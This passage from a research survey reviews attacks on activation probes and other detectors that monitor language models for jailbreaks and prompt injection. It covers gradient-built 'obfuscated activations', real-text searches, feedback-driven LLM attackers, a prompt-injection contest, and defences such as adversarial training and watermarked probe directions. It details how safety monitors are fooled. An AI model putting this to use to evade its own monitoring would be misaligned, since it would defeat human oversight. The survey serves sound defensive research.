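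The real bias must be much smaller than this, because Anthropic's collections were not limited to attacks that had beaten a filter, and the text classifiers in the comparisons were not the ones that people had attacked. However, Anthropic made these classifiers by training related models on similar data, so they probably share some weaknesses with the attacked ones. The 2025 post also warns that probes might be less robust than text classifiers under direct attack, partly because probes are built into the model that the attacker is trying to manipulate.

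The results on fixed sets of attacks justify running a probe alongside a text classifier, but not replacing the classifier with it. The probe adds almost no computation and catches some attacks that the classifier misses. It also raises false alarms on technical subjects and misses attacks in unfamiliar styles, even when nobody is trying to exploit it, and tests on fixed attacks don't measure how quickly someone would find more weaknesses.

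## Attacks aimed at activation detectors

An attacker who knows that a detector reads activations can look for an input that produces both a harmful answer and a low detector score. Bailey and colleagues call activations that look harmless to the detector during such an attack "obfuscated activations". They published their study in December 2024 and a revised version in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Their strongest attacker had much more access than a customer of Claude or GPT has. Other researchers have tested attackers with less access, including contestants who learned only how far each attempt had got.

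### Attacks on the model's input vectors

Bailey and colleagues trained detectors, including linear probes, small neural networks and anomaly detectors, on activations from Llama-3-8B, an open model. The training data consisted of harmless conversations and plain harmful requests with harmful answers, and contained no jailbreaks. Some detectors read activations only at the last token of the prompt, and others read them at every token of the answer. The researchers measured recall at a 1% false positive rate.

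The first tests used well-known jailbreaks that nobody had designed to evade probes. Small neural networks and linear probes trained by logistic regression caught more than 90% of attacks of the median jailbreak type. Detectors that read the model's answer did best.

The researchers then used gradients to adjust added material until the model answered and the detector's score fell. The detector's recall often dropped from 100% to 0%, while about 90% of the jailbreaks still worked. The same material worked on harmful requests not used in the search.

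An ordinary user could not have run this attack. A language model replaces each token with a vector from a fixed table before its first layer, so someone who types text can choose only among the vectors in that table. Bailey and colleagues bypassed the table and inserted 16 vectors of their own, which could take any values. Each vector in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 numbers, so they could use gradients to adjust 65,536 numbers in total. Vectors found this way generally do not correspond to any text.

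The attack still tells us something useful about the detectors, because it shows how much control over activations is possible. In one demonstration, the researchers made the detector's scores across layers and tokens form a QR code linking to the study's website. In another experiment, however, they could not make the activations almost completely unlike the normal ones without changing the model's behaviour.

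In a smaller experiment, Bailey and colleagues attached 52 linear probes to the layers of an image classifier and altered 100 pictures very slightly to try to fool it. Probes in the early and middle layers kept much of their accuracy when the attack targeted only the classifier's final output, but the accuracy of most probes fell to zero when the attack targeted them too. Someone who had run only the first test might have concluded that the inner layers were naturally robust.

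### Transfer between detectors

Companies don't usually publish the details of their detectors, so it matters whether an attack on one detector also gets past another. Bailey and colleagues tested this with the altered input vectors and found that attacks often transferred. Attacks on a linear probe also got past detectors built from small neural networks. Attacks on detectors that read the answer also got past detectors that read the prompt, but not the reverse.

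Anomaly detectors showed a similar asymmetry. Attacks on probes did not fool anomaly detectors, but attacks on an anomaly detector also fooled probes that read the prompt. Bailey and colleagues offer a geometric explanation, which they call speculative. A probe divides activation space with a boundary, and an attacker can get activations onto the harmless side by moving them far from all normal activations. An anomaly detector flags such activations. To fool it, the attacker has to move the activations in among those of harmless prompts, where a probe is likely to classify them as harmless too.

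If this is right, adding a prompt probe to an anomaly detector does little to stop an attacker who can already beat the anomaly detector. Adding an anomaly detector to a probe would help more, though it would also cause false alarms on unusual but harmless requests.

If the guarded model has open weights, transfer also makes it more useful for an attacker to practise on a home-made probe. The experiments don't show whether an attack developed on an open model would fool a probe on a closed one, because all the detectors compared read the activations of Llama-3-8B.

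### The loss of correctness when writing SQL

A model may be able to hide harmful activations and still answer, but the answer could be worse. The jailbreak results give little information about this, because the automatic judge rated how harmful an answer was without testing whether its instructions would work. Bailey and colleagues therefore used a harmless task with checkable answers. They built detectors to recognise when Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, was writing SQL, the standard language for querying databases. They could then run each query and compare its output with the correct result.

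Two of the four detectors used named features of a sparse autoencoder, and the other two were probes on ordinary activations. Altered input vectors reduced the recall of all four to nearly zero. Almost all the answers still contained SQL, so the attack succeeded by a simple test of whether the behaviour had survived.

But the queries were more often wrong. The researchers made the SQL harder to hide by averaging each detector's scores over more of the model's 26 layers. For all four detectors, the share of correct queries fell as the number of layers grew, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation was entirely below zero. The drop was somewhat larger with the detectors based on a sparse autoencoder. In the ICLR version, Bailey and colleagues call this loss of accuracy an "obfuscation tax".

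This tax differs from the jailbreak tax on encoded requests, which comes largely from decoding. In the SQL task the request is in plain language, and performance drops when the attacker forces the model away from the activations it would normally use. This drop is the best direct evidence that a detector can read something the model needs. Apparently, a model can represent "this is SQL" in many ways, but only some of them help it work out the right query.

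It is uncertain how much this performance loss would hinder someone seeking help with a weapon. The experiment covered one task and a model with 2 billion parameters, and a larger model might have more capacity to spare. The loss would also protect mainly against requests that require difficult reasoning, because a model could probably still recall a dangerous fact with its activations disguised.

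### Real text with full access

White-box attackers can also restrict themselves to real text, which anyone could then send. They choose tokens from the model's vocabulary and use gradients to decide which changes to try. The restriction makes the search harder, but several studies from 2026 show that it often succeeds against detectors on open models.

In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attacked four detectors on two older models, Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B. HiddenDetect measures how close a prompt's activations are to a refusal. SaP treats safety as a region of activation space enclosed by several flat boundaries. HSF uses a small neural network on the last layer, and GradSafe reads gradients instead of activations. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of a sample of ordinary requests.

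HiddenDetect caught 83% of ordinary jailbreaks produced by a standard search. When the search also targeted HiddenDetect, its recall fell to 4% on Llama 2 and 0% on Vicuna. Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 81% of the prompts and Vicuna to 90%. SaP's recall fell from 73% to 0% on both models. HSF caught only 38% of ordinary jailbreaks, and the targeted attack reduced this to 28% on Llama 2 and 0% on Vicuna. GradSafe's recall fell from 71% to 12% on Llama 2 and 0% on Vicuna.

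HiddenDetect is a particularly easy target because suppressing the model's refusal, which a jailbreak has to do anyway, also lowers the detector's score.

JBShield computes one score for toxic content and another for signs of a jailbreak, and raises an alarm only if both are high. Its developers tested it against an attack adapted to its design and reported that no attempt succeeded. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) tested it again on Llama-3-8B with 100 harmful requests. Unlike with HiddenDetect, getting past the model's refusals was rarely enough to evade the detector. An attack that only suppressed refusals almost always failed, because JBShield caught about 93% of the resulting prompts.

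When the attack also targeted the detector, JBShield caught none of the prompts in the strongest setting, and 53.4% of them produced harmful answers. JBShield raises an alarm only when two scores are both high, so the attacker only had to lower one of them, the toxic score. The 53.4% excludes 12 of the original 100 requests because the search never found a candidate for them, so the attack worked on about 47 of the 100. A simpler version that targeted only the toxic score also worked on 47 requests, or 50% of 94. JBShield can also change the model's activations when it detects a problem, and with this switched on, the best attack succeeded 30.7% of the time.

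Both papers also introduce a detector that withstands attacks better. Derya and Sunar's detector measures how strongly a prompt's activations resemble refusal at several layers and tokens. This gives 15 numbers, and the detector flags unusual combinations of them. An attacker has to suppress refusal to get an answer, but suppressing it disturbs the normal pattern. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, the best attack succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation.

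Zhang and colleagues' detector also looks for unusual patterns across layers, based on which stored examples a prompt's activations are closest to. Under a targeted attack it kept a recall of 76% on Llama 2 and 85% on Vicuna. The researchers estimate the share of attacks that both escape detection and produce a harmful answer as

$$\text{evasive success} = \text{attack success} \times (1-\text{recall})$$

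For Llama 2, this gives 0.72 × 0.24, or about 17%. The formula assumes that escaping the detector and getting a harmful answer are independent, but the reason to expect an activation detector to work is that these goals conflict. Without the independence assumption, the figure could be anywhere from 0% to 24%.

These results are encouraging, but the developers tested their detectors against attacks they designed themselves, as JBShield's developers had done. Zhang and colleagues' detector also has no gradient that an attacker can follow directly, so the researchers attacked an approximation of it. A poor approximation can make a detector look stronger than it is. JBShield's earlier failure is a good reason to wait for outsiders to attack these detectors.

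Results on very small models are mixed as well. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) describes a trained detector that resisted an attack re-optimised against it. However, neither it nor the other improved detectors caught the original attacks on the test's two larger models, which had only 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tested Attention Tracker, a detector that reads how strongly a model's tokens attend to one another. It had done well on existing attacks, but its apparent effectiveness changed considerably when the researchers optimised attacks against it.

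### A direct comparison with a text classifier

Few of these studies include a text classifier. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* includes one in its prompt-injection test on Qwen3-4B. The same added text cut the probe's recall from 100% to 47.5% and the text classifier's from 62.5% to 60%. These percentages would fit a test set of 40 injections. If so, the classifier missed one more injection than before.

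The text classifier's higher recall doesn't show that it is more robust, because the attack targeted only the probe. The experiment measures whether an attack on activations carries over to text, and apparently it does not, at least for these two detectors. A fair test of robustness would give the same attacker the same amount of computation against each detector in turn.

Text filters also do badly when attackers target them, and Nasr and colleagues found that combining several did not stop their attacks. They also broke Data Sentinel, which gives a language model a small dummy task and checks whether outside text distracts it from that task. Its developers had trained it to resist adaptive attacks and reported that it missed almost none. Under the new attack, the model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. Failing under a white-box attack therefore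 doesn't make a probe worse than many text detectors, and the available results don't establish which kind fails sooner.

### Attackers who see only scores

Bailey and colleagues also tested a grey-box attacker, who could use only real text and saw the guarded model's output probabilities and the probe's score but no gradients. This attack reduced every probe's recall, but it defeated the probes less thoroughly and jailbroke the model less reliably than the altered input vectors had.

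The researchers ran a separate search for each of 20 harmful requests. The sample is small, so a probe that catches 10 of the 20 attacks could plausibly have a true recall anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The researchers also looked for a single piece of real text that would work on many requests and did not find one. Without such a text, a user who wanted help with a long project would have to repeat the search for every question.

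They add in their ICLR abstract that some probe designs are more robust than others. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) shows how design can matter. Its system used a probe to decide when to push the model towards refusing. One version of the probe averaged over the whole prompt, and another gave more weight to the tokens that looked most harmful. The researchers searched for added text that would lower the averaging probe's score. They describe the attacker as white-box, but the search used no gradients.

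The averaging probe had caught every harmful prompt in the test. With the added text, it caught none, and the attack success rate rose from 6.7% to 95%, the same as with no defence. The text had come from a search on other prompts, so this was a universal attack on the probe in real text, which Bailey and colleagues had not managed to find. Their task was harder, though, because here the model answered 95% of the requests without a defence, so the text had to fool only the probe and not also overcome the model's refusals.

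The same text lowered the weighted probe's median score only from 46.0 to 45.7. Because a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, text added after a request can dilute an average but cannot change the activations at the request itself. Text placed before the request can change them, so this design protects only against text added afterward.

A much smaller search weakened the probe in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*. The probe reads the first five tokens of the answer. The attacker produced 21 variants of each attack and kept the one with the lowest probe score. On Llama, the probe caught 65% of the selected variants, and 30% of the attacks succeeded. A probe on Mistral, trained for one specific kind of attack, caught none. Another test placed harmless text before the harmful part of the answer. The Llama probe caught every attack in this test, but it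 also flagged every harmless example, so it was reacting to the opening text.

### A language model that learns from its mistakes

In *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, Blandfort and Graham (2025) tested attackers with no access to gradients or model internals. They followed a published method to rebuild a probe for high-stakes conversations on Llama-3.3-70B, and used it as the target. A general language model, with no additional training, read a description of the probe, wrote a batch of example conversations and was then told which ones the probe had misjudged. It used this feedback to write the next batch.

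When GPT-5 tried to write high-stakes conversations that the probe would miss, it succeeded in 8% of attempts in the first batch and 63.6% in the second half of the run. Its success rate at causing false alarms rose from 20% to 88%. Other attackers improved less. Llama-3.3-70B, the model the probe was monitoring, reached 42% on missed conversations, while OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b stayed below 4%.

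The failures followed understandable patterns. The probe missed important hospital tasks described in a flat administrative tone. A similar probe on a smaller model flagged a 99-cent purchase of digital paintbrushes because the licence contained threatening legal language.

This attack targeted only classification. The attacking model wrote both sides of each conversation, so it never had to persuade a guarded model to produce anything harmful. It only had to fool the probe, which is one of the two conditions for a successful jailbreak, and it could do so without having to preserve the quality of an answer. Blandfort and Graham also used the probe's default threshold of 0.5 instead of fixing a low false positive rate, relied on another language model to decide which conversations were high-stakes, and did not attack a text classifier for comparison. The result shows how quickly feedback helps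 an attacker, but 63.6% is not an estimate of how often a jailbreak would succeed.

*RL-Obfuscation* (2025) reports that researchers can train language models to evade some activation detectors, but that other detectors stay robust.

### The LLMail-Inject contest

The largest test with human attackers was a contest in prompt injection. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes this public contest, in which 839 people tried to take over a simulated email assistant. Contestants wrote emails that the assistant read while helping a user with something else. An attempt succeeded if the email got past a detector and made the assistant send a message the user had not requested. Contestants knew how the detectors worked and learned which steps each attempt had completed, but did not see the assistant's reply. The contest did not penalize failed attempts.

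One of the defences was TaskTracker, a linear probe described in *Get my drift?* (2024). It compares a model's activations before and after the model reads outside material, and raises an alarm if the difference suggests a new task. Its developers tested it against two handwritten attacks meant to disguise the new task. They suspected that evasion would be hard because the change in activations is linked to how the model handles instructions. An attacker may also not know the user's original request, and so be unable to predict the starting activations.

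The contest compared TaskTracker with a commercial text classifier from Microsoft and a general language model instructed to look for injections. The organisers tuned the detectors to keep false positives below 5%. The table gives the share of teams that beat each defence on the hardest level when the assistant was GPT-4o-mini, and the average number of attempts that successful teams needed across all levels. The last two columns give recall from a later test, in which the organisers reran the detectors on every email that had triggered the assistant's tool. For this test, they used thresholds that raised no false alarms on their harmless test emails.

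| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Attempts before first success | Recall, first phase | Recall, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% | 89 | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| TaskTracker on Phi-3 | 44.0% | 159 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| Language model as judge | 31.8% | 506 | 99.4% | 96.5% |

The activation detector beat the text classifier on every measure. The gap in recall grew in the second phase, held in spring 2025 with stronger defences and a ban on reusing old attacks. Versions of TaskTracker built on newer models caught 99.1% and 99.8% of the attacks in that phase. The averages of 89 and 159 attempts are rough because the number of attempts varied greatly between teams, but TaskTracker had the higher average on all four levels.

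But the judge, which reads text, did even better in the first phase, so the result doesn't support the claim that reading activations is generally better than reading text. The judge cost much more to run than the text classifier. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that text classifiers struggle here because real emails usually contain instructions, which can look much like an attack, and that future detectors should consider what the user asked for.

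TaskTracker used Microsoft's open Phi models, but the assistant in the first column of the table was GPT-4o-mini, a closed OpenAI model. So the probe apparently read the activations of a separate model that processed the same email. An attacker could in principle fool that model without affecting the assistant, just as with a text classifier. The argument that hiding harmful activations damages the guarded model's own answer therefore cannot explain TaskTracker's advantage in that comparison.

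The contest offers weak evidence that evading detection conflicts with making an attack succeed. In the first phase, about 19% of the emails that a detector caught had triggered the assistant's tool, compared with 4% of those that no detector caught. But these figures cover text detectors as well as TaskTracker, and the difference could also arise because emails with hardly any instruction in them escape detection and achieve nothing.

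The text classifier and TaskTracker tended to miss different attacks. 11.0% of first-phase attacks got past both, close to the 9.5% expected if their misses were independent, and the correlation between their misses was only about 0.07. This is partly because many teams wrote emails to beat one particular detector, which produced emails that fooled one and not the other. When contestants had to beat all the defences at once, 16.6% of teams succeeded on the hardest first-phase level with GPT-4o-mini, and none succeeded against that model in the second phase.

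### From white-box failures to ordinary users

The table lists the main attacks on activation detectors. Recall before an attack was measured on plain harmful inputs or on attacks that did not target the detector.

| Detector and study | Attacker's access | Recall before and after | Harmful answers under attack | Text classifier on the same attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes on Llama-3-8B, Bailey and colleagues | White-box, altered input vectors | 100% to 0% | About 90% | Not tested |
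| The same probes, Bailey and colleagues | Grey-box, real text | Partial fall, 20 requests | Less reliable | Not tested |
| HiddenDetect on Llama 2, Zhang and colleagues | White-box, real text | 83% to 4% | 81% | Not tested |
| SaP on Llama 2, Zhang and colleagues | White-box, real text | 73% to 0% | 62% | Not tested |
| JBShield, Derya and Sunar | White-box, real text | 93% to 0% | 53.4% | Not tested |
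| Prompt-injection probe, *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* | White-box, real text | 100% to 47.5% | Model kept obeying | 62.5% to 60%, not targeted |
| Averaging probe, *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* | Described as white-box, no gradients used | 100% to 0% | 95% | Not tested |
| High-stakes probe, Blandfort and Graham | Black-box with feedback | Successful evasions rose from 8% to 63.6% | No answers involved | Not tested |
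| TaskTracker on Phi-3, Abdelnabi and colleagues | Black-box with feedback | 76.1% on first-phase attacks | 44% of teams succeeded | 60.4% recall, 60% of teams succeeded |

A white-box attack that succeeds with real text proves that an evading input exists and that a user could send it. It shows little about how long an attacker without gradients would need to find one. For open models, the difference between these attackers is small, because anyone can download the weights and run the same search. The attacker may lack only the company's probe, and a home-made probe may be a good enough substitute if real-text attacks transfer between probes as well as attacks with altered vectors did.

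The white-box figures are a poor guide to how often ordinary users would succeed against closed models. Outsiders cannot compute the gradients that most of these attacks relied on, or insert their own input vectors, as Bailey and colleagues did in their strongest attack. Many of the detectors were also simpler than those companies use. HiddenDetect and JBShield read the last token of the prompt, so an attacker has to disguise the activations only at that position. An attacker has many more chances to fail against a probe that follows a long answer, although Bailey and colleagues defeated probes of this kind with altered vectors.

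Closed models may still be vulnerable to such attacks. Blandfort and Graham's attackers improved quickly with feedback, and Boundary Point Jailbreaking beat commercial text classifiers using only the feedback that any blocking detector gives. None of the studies in the table ran a comparable search against a probe on a large commercial model. Running one against both a probe and a text classifier, with the same budget for each, would directly measure the difference in the effort needed to beat them.

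## Attempts to make activation detectors harder to fool

Researchers have tried to strengthen activation detectors by retraining them, changing the model they monitor, using activations from more tokens and layers, and keeping part of the detector secret. Some of these changes make attacks take more effort, while others only change which attack works.

### Retraining the probe on successful attacks

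When an attack gets past a probe, the developer can add it to the probe's training data. If harmful activations took only a limited number of forms, enough rounds of this would cover them all. Bailey and colleagues tested the idea on Llama-3-8B by having an attacker and a defender take turns. In each round, the attacker optimised new input vectors that made the model answer harmful requests and fooled the current probe. The defender then trained a new probe on the activations from that attack and every earlier one.

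Bailey and colleagues used a small neural network and, separately, a group of linear probes, because a single linear probe might not have had the capacity to learn so many attacks. Both learned to catch every past attack, but after more than 70 rounds the attacker could still fool the latest probe. The attacks kept producing harmful answers at a high rate against the neural network and about half the time against the group of linear probes. The researchers suspect the lower rate came from failures in the search for attacks rather than from a real obstacle.

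The activations that fooled the probe shifted from round to round among those of harmless prompts. So a model can apparently give harmful answers from dozens of regions of activation space, each of which a probe has to learn separately. The number of these regions may still be finite. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that the probe might have become robust after many more rounds, although they saw no clear sign of progress.

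The attacker in this experiment could insert any vectors, and the probes read only the last token of the prompt. Real text can produce far fewer activation patterns, so a company that retrains on text attacks might exhaust them sooner. In this experiment, retraining only replaced one weakness with another, but it does stop known jailbreaks, which is useful when finding new ones is slow.

### Training the guarded model to stay readable

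Bailey and colleagues also tried changing the model instead of the probe. In obfuscated adversarial training, the developer trains a probe, freezes it, and then repeatedly searches for input vectors that fool it. After each search, the developer adjusts the model's weights until the probe classifies those inputs correctly. The aim is a model that cannot easily produce harmful answers without activating the direction the probe measures.

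The training made attacks much slower. A 256-step search against the original Llama-3-8B took about 10 minutes on one graphics processor. It found vectors that produced harmful answers 95% of the time and reduced the probe's recall to zero. After the training, the attacker needed 16,384 steps, or about 10 hours, and got harmful answers only 35% of the time, but the probe's recall was still zero. The vectors worked on many requests, so an attacker with this kind of access would have to run the 10-hour search only once.

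A 2026 follow-up attacked two smaller Llama 3.2 models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, that had gone through similar training. Six probes monitored each model, with thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless examples. The attacker had full access and could alter the input vector of every token in the prompt. The table gives the share of attacked prompts that the probes detected.

| Search steps | 1-billion-parameter model | 3-billion-parameter model |
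|---|---|---|
| 32 | 21.7% | 61.7% |
| 64 | 1.7% | 35.0% |
| 128 | 0% | 13.3% |
| 256 | 0% | 0% |

After 256 steps of the attacker's search, the probes detected none of the 60 cases on either model. An automatic judge gave the answers an average harmfulness score of 0.81 out of 1, compared with 0.85 for attacks that ignored the probes, all of which the probes caught. On the smaller model, evading the probes lowered the average score by 0.14 after 32 steps but by only 0.05 after 256.

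The follow-up also examined why the defence failed. Some of the fine-tuned weights added a signal along the probes' direction, which helped detection, since removing it lowered the probes' scores. In the smaller model, the signal remained during the attack but was tiny compared with the shift the attack caused. In the larger model, the strongest attack reduced the signal by about 65%.

The author cautions that two particular models failed under one kind of attack, which doesn't show that the method fails in general. The 60 cases were 20 prompts, each attacked from three starting points. The experiment used one trained model of each size and no untrained model for comparison, so it can't measure how much harder the training made the attack.

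Circuit breakers, an earlier way of changing the model, scramble its activations when it starts to produce something harmful. Bailey and colleagues got harmful answers from a model with circuit breakers 95% of the time, using input vectors optimised to produce a long harmful answer instead of just an agreeable opening. Many probes also missed the attack, although it hadn't targeted any of them. They argue that the attack had to hide the harm from whatever triggers the scrambling, and that this hid it from the probes too. If so, a circuit breaker and a probe on the same model may share a weakness. Derya and Sunar cite Schwinn and Geisler, who broke both publicly released circuit-breaker models every time after making three changes to the attack in the original evaluation.

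### Reading more than the last token

A probe that reads only the prompt's last token relies on evidence of harm reaching that token's activations. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) found that it often doesn't. The probes followed the design of SafeSwitch, a system that pushes a model towards refusing when a last-token probe flags a prompt. Doda trained them on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then wrapped new harmful requests in standard jailbreak templates.

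The probes caught about 95% of the plain requests but far fewer of the wrapped ones. They also flagged many harmless questions that sound alarming. Making the probes up to 16 times wider improved detection slightly on two models and worsened it on the third.

Doda then applied the same probes to earlier tokens. In 279 of the missed jailbreaks, the original request could be located inside the wrapping, and the probe flagged all 279 at the request's own tokens. The activations there contained evidence that the probe could no longer detect by the end of the prompt. Taking the highest score from any token was useless, because it flagged every harmless question as well as every jailbreak.

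The pattern of activations across the prompt was more informative. Doda compressed each token's activations to 64 numbers and fitted two hidden Markov models, which describe a sequence as moving between a few unobserved states. One learned from harmful prompts and the other from harmless ones. A new prompt of T tokens, with compressed activations z, gets the score

$$s = \frac{1}{T}\Big[\log p_{\text{harm}}(z_{1:T}) - \log p_{\text{harmless}}(z_{1:T})\Big]$$

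which is high if the sequence fits the harmful model better. The table compares this score with the last-token probe.

| Guarded model | Wrapped requests caught, last token | Wrapped requests caught, sequence | Alarming harmless questions flagged, last token | Alarming harmless questions flagged, sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 98.1% | 23.0% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.9% | 97.0% | 32.5% | 15.0% |
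| OLMo3-7B | 63.6% | 97.0% | 36.0% | 6.0% |

The sequence score improves both measures on all three models without any jailbreaks in its training data. Doda presents it as a way to diagnose the failure, not as a finished detector, and did not test attacks against it. Since the score is an average over the whole prompt, an attacker might be able to lower it by adding harmless text.

### Requiring several pieces of evidence

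In the training method that He and colleagues published in April 2026, a probe averages its most suspicious windows, and this penalty discourages uneven scores in harmless exchanges:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{var}} = \frac{\sum_t p_t(\bar z_t - \mu)^2}{\sum_t p_t}, \qquad p_t = \sigma(\bar z_t/\tau_s)$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the probe's smoothed raw score at token t, and μ is the average of these scores weighted by $p_t$, which gives suspicious passages more influence. The constant $\tau_s$ controls how much more influence they get. The researchers apply the penalty only to harmless exchanges because a harmful one may contain several separate harmful passages. Applying it to every exchange generally made the probes worse.

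On chemical weapons questions with Llama-3.1-8B, the average over windows raised a score that emphasises low false positive rates from 78.9% to 81.0%, and the penalty raised it to 81.7%. These gains are modest, since results varied by one to three points between runs. Changing which activations the probe reads had a larger effect. Each layer of a model has an attention mechanism and a small neural network, and both add their output to a running total passed to the next layer. Most probes read this total. Reading the small network's output instead improved the chemistry score by 7 to 12 points, depending on the model.

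He and colleagues tested the probes only on fixed collections of attacks. In live use, their probe averages raw scores over 16 tokens, then applies a moving average that gives each new value a weight of 0.1. If the raw score jumped from −4 in harmless text to +6 in harmful text, the final score would become positive only at the fourteenth harmful token. Requiring this much evidence reduces false alarms, such as when a biologist mentions one toxin, but it may also help an attacker who scatters harmful details through an innocent discussion.

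### Following a prompt from layer to layer

An attacker who has to make the activations look harmless in every layer has less freedom than one who has to do so in a single layer. Manifold Trajectory Kinetics, the detector that Zhang and colleagues published in June 2026, relies on this. It stores the last-token activations of 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts. For a new prompt, it sorts these examples at each layer by how close their activations are to the prompt's. It then records the position of the nearest harmless example:

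$$r_\ell = \min\{k : \text{the } k\text{th closest example at layer } \ell \text{ is harmless}\}$$

The value at each layer is the rank of the harmless example closest to the prompt, so if the three closest examples are harmful and the fourth is harmless, the value is 4. In practice, the detector averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless examples to reduce noise. A harmless prompt usually has low values at every layer, while a jailbreak tends to be near harmful examples in some layers and near harmless ones in others. An anomaly detector trained only on harmless prompts flags unusual sequences of values, so the developer needs no examples of jailbreaks.

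A small change in the activations often leaves the order of the examples unchanged, so the detector has no gradient for an attacker to follow. Zhang and colleagues instead attacked three approximations of the detector. The first pulled the prompt's activations towards all the harmless examples, the second towards only the nearest one, and the third towards the harmless examples and away from the harmful ones. They tried each with nine weights on evasion.

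Average recall on Llama 2 was 85% over these 27 attacks. This overstates how well the detector works, because some of the attacks almost never made the model give a harmful answer. The nine attacks that pulled towards the nearest harmless example mostly failed in this way, and average recall without them is 80%. When the attack that pulled towards all the harmless examples put the most weight on evasion, recall fell to 29%, but the model gave harmful answers to only 21% of the prompts, compared with 62% at the lightest weight. Evading the detector therefore conflicted with getting a harmful answer, which supports the argument for activation detectors.

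All these results allow 5% false positives. Even against ordinary jailbreaks, which weren't designed to evade the detector, recall fell from 93% at that rate to 74% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%. A blocking filter needs a false positive rate close to 0.1%. Zhang and colleagues also did not try a search that uses the detector's actual score instead of gradients. They acknowledge that a stronger attack might keep the activations among those of harmless examples in every layer. Bailey and colleagues produced roughly this kind of activations when they attacked other anomaly detectors, though they altered input vectors instead of text.

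Derya and Sunar's detector, which looks for unusual patterns of refusal across layers and tokens, uses a similar idea. For robustness, they rely on the conflict an attacker faces between suppressing refusal and keeping its normal pattern. They don't claim that the number of measurements makes the detector robust, since Bailey and colleagues beat detectors that read thousands of numbers. Recalibrating JBShield, an older detector Derya and Sunar had broken, with 10 to 50 examples did not stop their attack.

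### Secret directions

Anyone with a copy of a guarded model can train a probe on it that will probably resemble the company's. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* by choosing the probe's direction at random and then training the model to use it. They follow a principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except a secret key.

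The key determines a random direction $w_\ell$ for each monitored layer. The detector measures how closely the activations at each token of the answer match these directions:

$$c_t = \sum_\ell \frac{h_t^\ell\cdot w_\ell}{\lVert h_t^\ell\rVert\,\lVert w_\ell\rVert}$$

Fine-tuning pushes $c_t$ up in harmful answers and down in harmless ones by minimising

$$\sum_t\big[\text{KL}_t \mp \lambda\,\omega_t\,c_t\big]$$

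with the minus sign for harmful answers and the plus sign for harmless ones. $\text{KL}_t$ measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the original, λ sets the strength of the watermark, and $\omega_t$ gives later tokens more weight because harm usually becomes more explicit as an answer continues. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost unrelated. With 4,096 dimensions, their cosine similarity is typically about 0.016. A detector that an attacker builds with another key therefore gives limited help against the real one.

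Aremu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with an automated search that repeatedly rewrites prompts. One version of the search did not take the detector into account, while another version tested its prompts against a substitute detector. A smaller Qwen3Guard replaced the two text classifiers, a separately trained probe replaced the ordinary probe, and a watermark with a different key replaced the original watermark. The table gives the share of harmful answers that escaped detection at a 1% false positive rate.

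| Detector | Search that ignored the detector | Search that practised on a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 88% | 79% |
| Ordinary probe | 75% | 93% |
| Watermark | 68% | 37% |

The ordinary probe used the same training data and layers as the watermark, so the difference between the last two rows shows how much the key helps. An attacker who practised on a home-made probe did better against the ordinary probe but worse against the watermark. Practising on four watermarks with different keys did not help against the watermark either. Only 16 of 1,000 candidates got past all four, and 6 of those 16 also got past a fifth.

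An attacker could ignore the watermark and escape 68% of the time, rather than the 37% that Aremu and colleagues emphasise. If each detector faces the more successful of the two searches, the watermark's lead over the next best detector shrinks from 42 percentage points to 20. However, Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard are public, so a real attacker could practise on exact copies and probably do better against them than in these tests.

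The defence depends on keeping both the key and the detector's verdicts secret. Attacks optimised against the correct key escaped detection every time, by construction. The attacker in these tests could query the model without limit but never learned whether an answer had been flagged, as with a monitor that silently collects evidence for later review. A filter that blocks answers reveals its verdicts, and Boundary Point Jailbreaking needs no other information. Aremu and colleagues make no claim about attackers who can query the detector.

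The watermark also lowered the model's scores on mathematics and programming tests by 1.3 to 2.2 percentage points, more than many companies would accept for a monitor that misses over a third of harmful answers. Another benefit is that a company can assign a different direction to each rule. In a test with 20 invented people whose secrets the model had memorised, the detector was right 80% of the time about whose secret an answer had revealed.

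### Who has attacked these defences

JBShield and circuit breakers both looked strong until outsiders attacked them, so a defence that only its developers have attacked deserves less confidence. The table shows who has tested each defence with attacks designed specifically against it.

| Defence | Attackers | Result | Effect on the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained probes | Bailey and colleagues, who also trained the probes | New attacks still worked after 70 rounds | Moves the weak point |
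| Obfuscated adversarial training | Its developers, then an outsider | Zero recall in both tests | 64 times as many search steps in the original test |
| Circuit breakers | Outsiders | Harmful answers 95% of the time | Moves the weak point |
| Multi-token training, He and colleagues | Nobody | Unknown | Unknown |
| Sequence score, Doda | Nobody | Unknown | Unknown |
| Manifold Trajectory Kinetics, Zhang and colleagues | Its developers | 80% to 85% average recall at 5% false positives | Fewer attacks succeed; extra cost not measured |
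| Refusal pattern, Derya and Sunar | Its developers | 7% of attacks succeeded | 13 times the computation |
| Activation watermarking, Aremu and colleagues | Its developers | 37% of harmful answers escaped | Makes practice on substitutes less useful |

Outside researchers tend to test defences they expect to break, and failed attacks are harder to publish, so the untested defences may not all be as weak as the tested ones.

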